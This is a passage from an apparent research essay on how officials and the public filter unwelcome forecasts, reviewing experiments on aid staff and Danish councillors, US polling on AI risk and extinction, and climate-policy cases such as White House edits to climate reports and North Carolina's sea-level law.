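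Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally, although some theories predict that a message works better on the group it targets. The team had also tried to replicate three highly cited strategies in five smaller studies with 3,216 participants in total, and found little evidence that they persuaded anyone. The message about scientific consensus did most to convince people that the world has warmed, but even it moved beliefs by only a few points (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026, *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*).

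Proposing a free-market remedy is one way to target a climate message at conservatives, and targeted messages generally had little effect in the megastudy. That makes 33 points look like the top of the plausible range. But the comparison is loose, because most of the megastudy's messages had to persuade people of something, which is harder than putting them off with a remedy they hate.

### Aid staff and the minimum wage

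These studies tested members of the public. Officials might do better, because they have training and many have a legal duty to be impartial. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested staff at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran British foreign aid. Of the 5,872 people invited, 2,878 responded, with response rates of 43% at the World Bank and 72% at DfID.

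They borrowed a puzzle that Kahan and colleagues had used on the American public. Participants read about a trial of a skin cream and saw these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse, since 223 out of 298 (75%) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of those who did not use it. The cream can still look effective because the largest number, 223, counts users who got better. Half of the participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the results favoured the cream.

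Kahan and colleagues had compared the skin cream question with one about gun control. Banuri and colleagues thought aid staff would disagree more about the minimum wage, so they used the same numbers in a question about local governments, some of which had raised their minimum wage. The columns showed whether the incomes of the poorest 40% of people had risen or fallen.

The staff answered the skin cream question correctly 65% of the time and the minimum wage question 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

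Most of the 20-point gap probably has a cause other than ideology. Banuri and colleagues asked staff to place themselves on a ten-point scale, from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger income differences as an incentive to work. When the data showed that the minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, staff at the egalitarian end were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly than staff in the middle. When the data showed that it raised incomes, staff at the other end were 7.2 points less likely than those in the middle to read it correctly. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 13 or 14 points. Views about inequality made no difference to how staff read the skin cream table.

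That is good evidence that ideology affects how officials read figures, since the errors changed direction when the data did. But the effect is small, and it doesn't explain why people with moderate views also did badly on the minimum wage question. They may have struggled because its story was more complicated than the one about the cream, with a decentralisation reform, natural barriers between localities and mobile capital. Many aid staff probably also had firm expectations about what minimum wages do, which could have skewed their answers without any motive to reach a particular conclusion. The gap in accuracy between the two questions remained after the researchers adjusted for mathematical ability and for how good the staff thought the study was, but those adjustments don't account for one story being harder to follow.

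Staff with economics degrees were slightly more accurate on both problems, by about 7 points. Staff who worked on poverty were no more accurate than their colleagues, even though the minimum wage question was closer to their jobs.

Political views may bias the people who produce estimates as well as those who read them. Banuri and colleagues cite work by Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, who inferred economists' politics from their earlier papers and found that these politics predicted the size of the estimates they published later, on subjects such as how much less people work when taxes rise. But the economists' beliefs about these subjects may have shaped their politics, since someone who has long believed that taxes discourage work has a reason to vote against them.

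### Councillors and public services

Politicians are harder to recruit. In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 (39%) took part. Danish councillors run schools, elder care and other services, and regularly decide whether to contract them out. The researchers measured how strongly each councillor preferred public to private provision, on a scale from 0 to 1, then gave them made-up satisfaction figures for two schools or two road maintenance suppliers. About 84% of users were satisfied with one and 75% with the other, but, as with the skin cream, councillors had to work out the percentages themselves.

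Some councillors compared unlabelled suppliers, such as "School A" and "School B", and 73–77% picked the better one, whatever their politics. Others saw the same figures with the suppliers labelled "public" and "private". Councillors with the strongest views were then right 84–98% of the time when the figures suited their views and 38–61% of the time when they did not. The effect was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. When 1,006 Danish citizens answered the questions two years later, they showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern, except on roads.

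Guessing would explain the councillors' results fairly well, though they may have been defending their opinions. The survey had no "don't know" option, so those who couldn't work out the percentages had to guess. About 75% were right about the unlabelled suppliers, as we would expect if half worked out the percentages and the other half guessed, since half of the guessers would be right by chance. If the guessers chose the kind of supplier they generally think is better once the labels appeared, everyone would be right when the figures agreed with their opinion, and half would be right when they didn't. The actual range was 84–98% when the figures agreed, just below the predicted 100%, and 38–61% when they didn't, with the predicted 50% near the middle.

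In this version, the guessers skip the evidence rather than twist it, and rely on what they already believed. Someone with no time to read a table might defend that as sensible. Some councillors probably did more than guess, because 38% is well below half and the instructions told them to judge by the figures alone. The researchers considered rational updating and mental shortcuts, but still thought motivated reasoning was the more likely explanation for their first results.

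The right fix depends on why officials misread a technical assessment. A colleague who understands it would help those who can't follow it, but those who misread it because they dislike the conclusion may not want the help.

### More evidence

Earlier research gave some reason to expect that providing more evidence would help. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson had found a tipping point beyond which people who keep encountering contrary information stop resisting it.

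The Danish researchers tried this with all their councillors, this time using figures on rehabilitation after injuries. Councillors saw results for one, three or five types of injury. For every type, one provider succeeded about 83% of the time and the other about 75%, so the extra tables all supported the same answer.

When the private provider was better, the councillors who most wanted that answer were 28 percentage points more accurate than those who least wanted it with one table, and 50 points more accurate with five tables. Most of the increase came from those who liked the answer, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. The accuracy of those who disliked it changed little and, if anything, fell. The gap grew by about as much when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant. Among citizens, the gap did not grow.

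This is hard to reconcile with councillors weighing each table fairly, because they should then have become more accurate as they saw more tables. Guessing could still explain part of it, since five tables take more work than one and more councillors may have given up and chosen the kind of provider they preferred. But if guessing explained all of it, councillors who disliked the correct answer should have done clearly worse with more tables, and the researchers could not show that they did.

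### Having to give reasons

Psychologists have often found that people think more carefully if they expect to explain themselves, so some scholars have recommended making politicians justify their use of evidence. A duty to respond, which obliges a government to answer an assessment in public, is based on the same idea. The Danish researchers tested, among other things, whether having to justify their answers would make councillors work harder on the evidence and whether it would make them less biased. The experiment involved 889 councillors and used a similar puzzle, this time about two suppliers of elder care whose users were 83% and 75% satisfied.

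A third of the groups saw anonymous suppliers and another third saw a municipal supplier and a private one. The rest also saw the municipal and private labels, but knew in advance that they would have to write up to three lines defending their choice to someone who disagreed. The researchers later ran the same experiment on 2,109 members of the public. This table gives the estimated share of right answers among people whose opinions the figures most strongly supported or contradicted:

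| | Figures support their view | Figures contradict their view | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no reasons required | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| Councillors, reasons required | 98% | 44% | 54 |
| Public, no reasons required | 83% | 32% | 51 |
| Public, reasons required | 81% | 47% | 34 |

Having to give reasons made the public less biased, although that result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). It made the councillors more biased, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

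Laziness does not seem to explain this. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors compared two schools by clicking on boxes that each hid one piece of information. Most people opened all ten boxes, and those who had to justify their choice opened no more than the others. But they looked at the contents for longer, an average of 29.3 seconds instead of 24.3. Members of the public also took longer when they had to give reasons, 16.5 seconds instead of 14.4.

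The councillors' written reasons suggest how they used the extra time. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them, and more often wrote about something else, such as fairness or how well educated the staff would be, when they did not. Newly elected councillors and members of the public did not switch arguments in this way, and having to give reasons did not increase the bias of councillors in their first year. This suggests that politicians learn the habit on the job. Interest in politics alone does not seem to explain it, since the most politically interested citizens were the ones whose bias fell.

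Voters punish politicians who change their minds, so an experienced councillor may treat a request for reasons as a request to defend a position. The instructions encouraged this by asking people what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent. The Danish researchers did not test a different exercise, in which a minister lists the findings she accepts and rejects and gives her probability for each.

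The wider question "which supplier performs best, and why?" also invites councillors to consider things that aren't in the table. A councillor who answered that the municipal supplier has better-trained staff got the puzzle wrong but may have given a sensible opinion about elder care. This is one experiment in one country. The researchers contacted the same 2,445 councillors in the same weeks for the schools and roads experiments, so the results probably come from one survey and should not count as independent confirmation.

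Politicians can also change what they say they value. In another experiment, left-wing politicians generally ranked academic results below pupils' well-being, but they reversed that ranking when they saw evidence that public schools had better academic results than private ones. An official may weigh losses however she likes when setting a decision threshold, but weights that change whenever the evidence does don't reflect her values.

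Asking people to explain things has also had mixed results among the public. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became less extreme after trying to explain how a policy works, apparently because they noticed how little they knew. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered attempts to replicate this finding, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. All three failed.

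### Discussion and outside checks

Banuri and colleagues tried discussion instead. At an annual retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered the minimum wage question alone in the morning, then again in 39 pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%.

This is weak evidence, as Banuri and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone was seeing the same problem for a second time, and no group repeated it without talking, so practice could explain the improvement. The World Bank's *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases*, a short summary of the research, reports the 12% without this caveat. The improvement was also smaller than it would have been if whoever had the right answer always persuaded the other person. In that case, a group in which 45% of people were right alone would be about 70% right in pairs.

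Banuri and colleagues think discussion helps with problems whose answer is obvious once somebody points it out. Forecasts of advanced AI rarely have such an answer. Someone can show a colleague that 223 out of 298 is about 75%, but not that the chance of losing control of AI is 5%.

Outside scrutiny has had more encouraging results. Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to US state legislators warning them that false statements could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Fact-checkers were then less likely to give those legislators a negative rating. Researchers also found that professional basketball referees favoured players of their own race, but a later study found no sign of the bias after the news media had covered the finding. In both cases, other people could count the mistakes, whereas a minister's forecast of AI risk may take decades to prove wrong.

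Professional norms may also matter. Kahan and colleagues found that judges and lawyers were less biased than the public when evaluating legal information. Their work requires them to set politics aside, unlike most of a politician's work. This is a reason to have someone other than a politician judge what an assessment shows, and to leave the politician to decide what to do about it.

### Wording, money already spent and inertia

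Some of the biggest effects in the aid staff survey were unrelated to ideology. Banuri and colleagues asked some staff to choose between two treatments for a disease that would infect 12,000 people. One treatment would certainly save 4,000. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. 22% chose the gamble. Other staff saw the same options described in terms of deaths, with 8,000 people certain to die under the first treatment, and 65% chose the gamble.

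The change of wording made a 43-point difference, compared with 6 or 7 points for moving from moderate to extreme views on inequality. The two versions were not exactly equivalent, since the first did not state that people who weren't saved would die. Even so, whoever summarises a risk assessment for a minister may influence her more by choosing "lives saved" or "lives lost" than through any political slant.

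Staff also found it hard to abandon a $500 million project after a change in policy had made it unlikely to achieve anything. On average, they put their likelihood of paying out the rest of the money at 40% when the organisation had already spent 30% of it, and at 49% when it had spent 70%. They thought their colleagues would be more likely to pay than they were, according to the World Bank. An official who believes this might not voice a doubt that many colleagues share.

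Field trials of how governments use research have found both success and failure, and ideology is not prominent in either. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, put more value on studies with larger samples, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending the letters.

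The Brazilian result shows that politicians can act on evidence, and that they sometimes fail to because they don't know about it. But a reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and offends nobody's principles, so the mayors had no cause for solution aversion. The experiment didn't test how they would have treated evidence for a measure their party opposed.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities had chosen to run these trials and would have known the results, but they adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a message that the city was already sending. If it had, the new wording could stay in use, but a completely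 new message needed somebody to set it up and keep it going.

Cities that ignore successful trials usually do so for reasons other than politics. Similarly, an agency that never answers an AI assessment may dislike its conclusions, or may have nobody whose job is to answer it.

### The missing experiment on AI

None of these researchers gave participants a forecast of AI risk to read. There is little research even on what officials think about AI in general. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials by Horowitz and Khan that focused on the adoption of technology such as autonomous vehicles and surgery.

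There is more evidence on the public, but it also comes from surveys. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 14,239 responses, found that perceived AI risk predicted views on regulation much better than left-right political position did. People may judge the risk first and then choose a policy. But solution aversion and solution attraction would produce the same pattern, because people who want regulation would come to see more risk and people who don't would see less. Only an experiment that varied the remedy could distinguish these explanations.

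There is reason to expect the filtering of AI forecasts to be worse than the errors in these studies. The aid staff and the councillors were reading tables with one right answer that anyone with a calculator could check. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens or fails to happen, so an official who wants a low number can usually find a respectable argument for it. On the other hand, the experiments used unpaid volunteers who had a few minutes and no stake in the result. An official who has a month, a team of analysts and a decision to live with may take more care.

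In a simple experiment, officials would all read the same forecast, but some would be told that the likely response was licensing and others that it was research money. The researcher should repeat it with a reassuring forecast and include officials from cautious bodies, because otherwise the experiment could detect filtering in only one direction.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. Suppose the researcher counts how many put the risk above some level, and about half do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 33-point difference between the groups, like the one among Campbell and Kay's Republicans, the researcher would need about 40 people in each group. For a 7-point difference, like the one between moderate and extreme aid staff, each group would need about 800. An experiment in a ministry with 80 people working on AI would therefore probably detect a difference of 33 points, but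 it could not rule out one of 7 points.

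## Surveys and text studies of who accepts forecasts of AI risk

In recent American polls, Republican voters worry about AI almost as much as Democratic voters do. If favoring deregulation made people reject forecasts of AI risk, Republicans should worry much less. The two groups disagree more when pollsters ask about the pace of development or the government's record.

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. But Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight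 in ten adults overall wanted this.

Saying that AI is developing "too quickly" expresses an opinion about policy as much as a forecast. Republicans in the poll cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China. Someone with those priorities could accept more risk before wanting to slow AI down, even if they thought AI was just as dangerous.

Other polls come closer to measuring that estimate. In early April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and about half of each party's supporters were very or somewhat concerned. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found almost no difference between the parties on how risky AI would be for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans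 Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) includes polling of 1,330 citizens on regulation.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2026 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| AI should be more regulated | YouGov, April 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
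| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose the federal government blocking state AI laws | YouGov, April 2026 | 50% | 28% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The small gaps between the parties are uncertain. YouGov's sample included 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about 10 points. Democrats could be anywhere from 14 points more concerned about extinction than Republicans to 6 points less concerned.

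The parties were 24 points apart on Annenberg's question and 6 points apart on YouGov's question about regulation, though the two seem to cover the same subject. For a Republican in early 2026, saying that the government had done too little meant criticising Trump, whereas YouGov's question did not mention the government. The pollsters also offered different answer choices, which probably explains some of the difference between the two gaps. When Annenberg named the politicians and asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues Annenberg tested.

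Some results do fit an ideological explanation. YouGov also asked about technology in general ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers attitudes to AI systems that might have experiences of their own. Members of the public further to the right were less in favour of regulating such systems now and more in favour of governments doing nothing, but this is a disagreement about the remedy.

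### Who worried first

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Republicans favoured deregulation long before anyone polled them about AI, so if that commitment had shaped their beliefs about AI, they should have been the less worried party from the start.

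Republicans were the party more worried about AI under Joe Biden, but not five months into Trump's second term. Voters may trust a new technology more when their own party governs, or they may copy their leaders. Either would be a partisan effect that has little to do with deregulation.

The partisan gap may have widened since. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran with *The Economist* around the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. The 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll came less than four months later, after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had opposed one. This pattern is consistent with solution aversion, in which doubts grow once a remedy becomes well known, but it could also reflect differences between the two pollsters. Only the same question from the same pollster could distinguish these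 explanations.

Americans' worry about extinction from AI has grown under a deregulatory government. YouGov (2025) reported that the share concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June. The share reached 45% in April 2026.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

Depending on the question, between 22% and 63% of Americans appear to accept that AI could wipe out humanity. These four results all come from 2026:

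- 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die (YouGov's June poll).
- 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.
- 45% were concerned about the possibility (YouGov's April poll).
- 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, in a Politico poll that Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes.

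Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could consistently disagree with Yudkowsky and call extinction unlikely, while also being concerned about it and seeing it as a real possibility. The wording changes the result by 41 points, about ten times the gap between the parties in YouGov's April poll. A minister can quote the 63% to present the public as alarmed or the 22% to present it as calm.

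None of these questions asked for a probability. A Republican and a Democrat who are both "somewhat concerned" might put the risk at 1% and 20%, so equal concern does not prove that they accept the same forecasts.

YouGov's June poll also included claims about AI by Pope Leo XIV without naming him. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with the claims at similar rates. YouGov takes this as a sign that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. Attributing the claims to him for half the sample would have shown how much his name affects agreement.

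### Republican voters and a Republican government

Republican voters seem to disagree with their own government about AI more than they disagree with Democrats. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80% of Democrats. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump put safety first, and 42% thought he put innovation first. While 77% of Republicans approved of his presidency, 40% approved of his handling of AI, though most of the rest were unsure rather than disapproving.

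Most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing of frontier models after lobbying by the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with a poll of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, released the next day. In the poll, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security.

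The institute wants such rules, so its poll deserves some skepticism. The same applies to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which found that voters of both parties chose mandatory safety standards whenever it offered them. But YouGov, which does not campaign for regulation, also found that 77% of Republicans wanted more regulation, so the advocates' results are probably roughly accurate.

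If voters of the two parties hold similar views and the people in power do not share them, that is only weak evidence that lobbying or the demands of office explain more than ideology does. The comparison is between what voters tell pollsters and what a government does, and only the government has to deal with the consequences of its choice.

Pollsters seldom mention that drawback. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. Goddard describes the public as split over whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Careful development sounds as if it has no drawbacks, but falling behind is an obvious one, and officials have to consider it every time.

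Politicians may also hold their party's principles more firmly than its voters do. Someone who has campaigned for smaller government for twenty years is probably more committed to it than the average Republican voter. Ideology could therefore still explain the gap between voters and office-holders.

The split among Trump's prominent supporters supports the lobbying explanation. In the week of the postponement, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists signed a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. Musk and Zuckerberg, who opposed the order, run companies that develop such models. But Sacks, an investor, believes that regulation harms innovation in general, and it is hard to separate his convictions from his interests.

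He reportedly objected that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, slow releases and give a later government something to make compulsory. These are arguments about the drawbacks of testing. Lobbying may have changed the policy without changing anyone's estimate of the danger, in which case it would not count as filtering.

Lobbyists have an easier job when voters have other priorities, because politicians can then disappoint voters on the issue without losing many of them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. Even among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name it.

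Some evidence from outside the United States suggests that social position matters more than ideology. In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI. Left-right views made no difference to their choices. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. They also favoured government over technology firms more strongly, the opposite of what the investors wanted in May. These respondents' views may differ from those of ministers, so a better test would put the same question, with the trade-offs included, to legislators and voters of each party.

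Party loyalty could still become more important. In a European study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing rules were adequate, but attitudes to regulation were more closely tied to politics among those who saw AI mainly as a risk.

### What newspapers and state committees emphasise

Documents show which risks people choose to write about. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 31,252 online articles about AI from six countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to find articles that described effects of AI, summarise the negative effects and sort them into categories from a standard list of AI risks. For American outlets, they added political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

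Right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, and left-leaning outlets to socioeconomic and environmental harms. The parties differed similarly in the AP-NORC poll, where Democrats cared more about the environment and Republicans more about foreign competitors. Earlier research on British newspapers is mixed. One study found that right-leaning papers stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy, but a later study of headlines found no strong polarisation.

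Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented. Their sample also ends before Trump's return to office.

Counting stories does not show which forecasts an editor rejected, or why. An editor who runs ten stories about deepfake fraud and none about job losses may believe forecasts of both. A researcher could learn more by comparing which outlets covered an alarming forecast and which covered a reassuring one of similar quality, though an editor might still have left one out because it was dull.

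In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in different sectors. The committees emphasised benefits more than risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague.

By contrast, 57% of registered American voters in a March 2026 NBC News poll thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34% thought the opposite (Smith 2026, *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*). But a committee that advises a state on using AI has an ordinary reason to emphasize the benefits, and that emphasis need not stop the state from acting. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research showing that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection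 laws.

Eighteen reports are too few to show much about party differences. If nine came from Republican states and nine from Democratic ones, and eight in one group but only three in the other played down the risks, the difference would be barely statistically significant.

Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the risks the committees raised with a list drawn from academic research, and found only a partial match. Academics have commitments too, and one member of the team works for an organisation that seeks to shape technology policy. The team acknowledges that neither policymakers nor researchers have an ideal view, so the mismatch could come from filtering by either group.

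Public consultations offer a better chance of detecting filtering in documents, because the same organisation often writes to successive governments. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups commented on AI policy under Biden and again before Trump's AI Action Plan. An association might call loss of control a serious danger in its letter to one administration and speculative in its letter to the next, with no new evidence in between. Its stated estimate would then have changed with the reader, as Prendergast's model of yes-men predicts.

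## Case histories from climate policy

US administrations that opposed regulation have received forecasts of climate change since the 1980s. Their drafts, emails and court papers often show whether a forecast was never commissioned, edited out, kept from senior officials, dismissed by the people who read it, or left unanswered.

### Editing: the White House and the research plan

Philip Cooney worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where his last job was leading the climate team. In 2001 he became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, where he edited federal reports on climate change. The *New York Times* published some of his edits in June 2005. He resigned within days and went to work for ExxonMobil.

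The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007) counts at least 294 edits by the White House Council on Environmental Quality to the 2003 strategic plan for climate research. Of these, 181 exaggerated or emphasised uncertainty and 113 played down the human role. Dozens reached the final text. Where scientists had written that warming "will" affect Arctic land, Philip Cooney, the council's chief of staff, wrote "may". Potentially "severe" impacts became "significant (positive or negative)" ones. Officials also stopped Thomas Karl, who ran the National Climatic Data Center, from telling Congress in his written testimony that there was a more than 95% probability that humans were largely responsible for many of the observed changes.

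Cooney said he was aligning the reports with administration policy, according to Government Executive's *Ex-Bush aide defends changes to global warming reports* (2007). He also said he had relied on a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee's Republicans defended him in their *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007). They wrote that nearly 30 agencies had commented on the plan, and that James Mahoney, a meteorologist, had the final say and rejected some of the edits. They also wrote that the Democrats had not interviewed anyone who was supposedly under pressure or asked outside experts to judge the changes.

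The Republicans had a point about method, because the figure of 294 includes only edits in one direction and so doesn't show how many went the other way. The best evidence on that is the testimony of James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist. He said the edits always raised doubt, according to the committee's summary of its *Hearing on Allegations of Political Interference with Science* (2007). The Democrats also suggested that politics may have shaped the testimony of Max Mayfield, director of the National Hurricane Center, but he says nobody told him what to say.

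Cooney's appeal to the academy is hard to reconcile with another set of papers. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was drafting a legal opinion that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. The draft quoted the academy's finding that recent changes were "likely mostly due to human activities". The council objected that the quotations were "unnecessary and extremely harmful to the legal case being made". This objection did not dispute the finding's accuracy. Lawyers do leave awkward facts out of briefs, so the episode is better evidence of what officials were willing to pass on than of what they believed.

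Editing can also lead to omission. Cooney wrote "These changes must be made" on a draft of the EPA's first national report on the environment. The EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, eventually cut the climate section before publication. The council's chairman testified that the cut was Whitman's idea and that she wanted to refer readers to a longer report. Cooney said his note was not an order.

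### Delay and dismissal: the National Climate Assessment

A whole assessment is harder to lose when the law requires one. Under the Global Change Research Act of 1990, the U.S. government must send the president and Congress an assessment of global change at least every four years, with projections for the next 25 to 100 years. The act does not require the president to respond, whereas the UK's Climate Change Act requires ministers to respond to their advisers.

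George W. Bush's administration missed its November 2004 deadline for the next climate assessment. Cooney's office had deleted nine references to the previous assessment, published in 2000, from drafts of the research plan. Cooney testified that he thought a legal settlement with the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank with oil-industry funding, barred the government from mentioning that assessment. But a White House colleague had told him in March 2003 that the lawsuit had ended without any agreement.

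Three environmental groups sued in November 2006. The government replied that it was preparing 21 separate reports that would together fulfil the duty, and that private groups had no right to sue over it, according to the court's opinion in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007). But the Act requires an assessment that "integrates" the findings, and a member of Congress is more likely to read one report than 21, even if the 21 might well have contained more science. Judge Saundra Armstrong ruled for the groups and set a deadline of 31 May 2008 (JURIST, *Federal judge orders Bush administration to produce reports on global warming*, 2007). The assessment came out that month, three and a half years late.

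During Donald Trump's first administration, when a National Climate Assessment was almost ready, some officials wanted to withhold it and fire the scientists, according to Waldman (2025), in *Trump dismisses scientists writing the National Climate Assessment*. They dropped the plan, and the White House released the report on the day after Thanksgiving in 2018, which only brought it more attention.

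In Trump's second term the administration intervened earlier. In April 2025 NASA ended its contract with the firm that coordinated the research programme behind the assessments, according to SEJ's *White House Ends Funding For Key US Climate Research Body* (2025). Later that month the White House dismissed the roughly 400 volunteers writing the sixth assessment and told them that its "scope" was being re-evaluated, according to Michigan Public's *White House dismisses authors of major climate report* (2025). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had already proposed discarding the work begun under Biden and choosing new authors.

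By July 2026 the office had reopened under a critic of climate science, according to *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026). On 25 August it proposed amending the 2023 fifth assessment to call its worst-case projections "implausible". *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) describes this as part of a shift away from precaution.

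The amendment is partly right, which makes it a good test. SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026) notes that UN scientists had said earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was not plausible. Bob Kopp, a climate scientist and one of the dismissed authors, also accepts that the highest-emissions scenario should not be treated as the expected future. His *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026) cites projections that give the world only a 0.5% chance of exceeding that scenario's level of warming influence in 2100. But he objects that the assessment already labels the scenario "Very High", and that people who build flood defences routinely plan for unlikely events.

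The same projections give about a 1% chance of ending up below the level in the assessment's "Low" scenario. Kopp concludes that the assessment's "Very Low" scenario is even less likely than its "Very High" one. Yet the amendment attaches no warning to the lowest projection, according to Pacenza and colleagues. Correcting only the alarming end of the range looks like filtering, because an office that only wanted to mark implausible scenarios would have marked both ends.

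The administration has not yet missed a deadline. The sixth assessment is due in late 2027, four years after the fifth, and a lawsuit over lateness would probably be premature before then. If a new case took as long as the last one, the sixth assessment would appear in spring 2031, more than two years after Trump's term ends.

### Limiting the forecast by law: North Carolina

North Carolina's legislature acted openly. In 2010, a panel of scientists advising the state's Coastal Resources Commission recommended that planners prepare for 39 inches of sea-level rise by 2100, within a possible range of 15 to 55 inches. Coastal developers and some county officials objected because they feared that land the state marked as a future flood zone would become harder to insure, build on and sell.

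An early version of the 2012 bill would have allowed state agencies to project sea-level rise only by extending historical records since 1900 in a straight line, which gives about 8 inches by 2100. By prescribing this method, legislators would have determined the forecast and excluded any evidence that the rise would accelerate.

After national ridicule, the legislature passed a milder act. It barred the commission from setting a rate of sea-level rise for regulation until July 2016 and ordered the panel to prepare a new report that also considered evidence of slower rise or falling seas. Local governments could still set their own rates. The act also required a study of the costs and benefits of regulation, which was the right place to consider the developers' worries.

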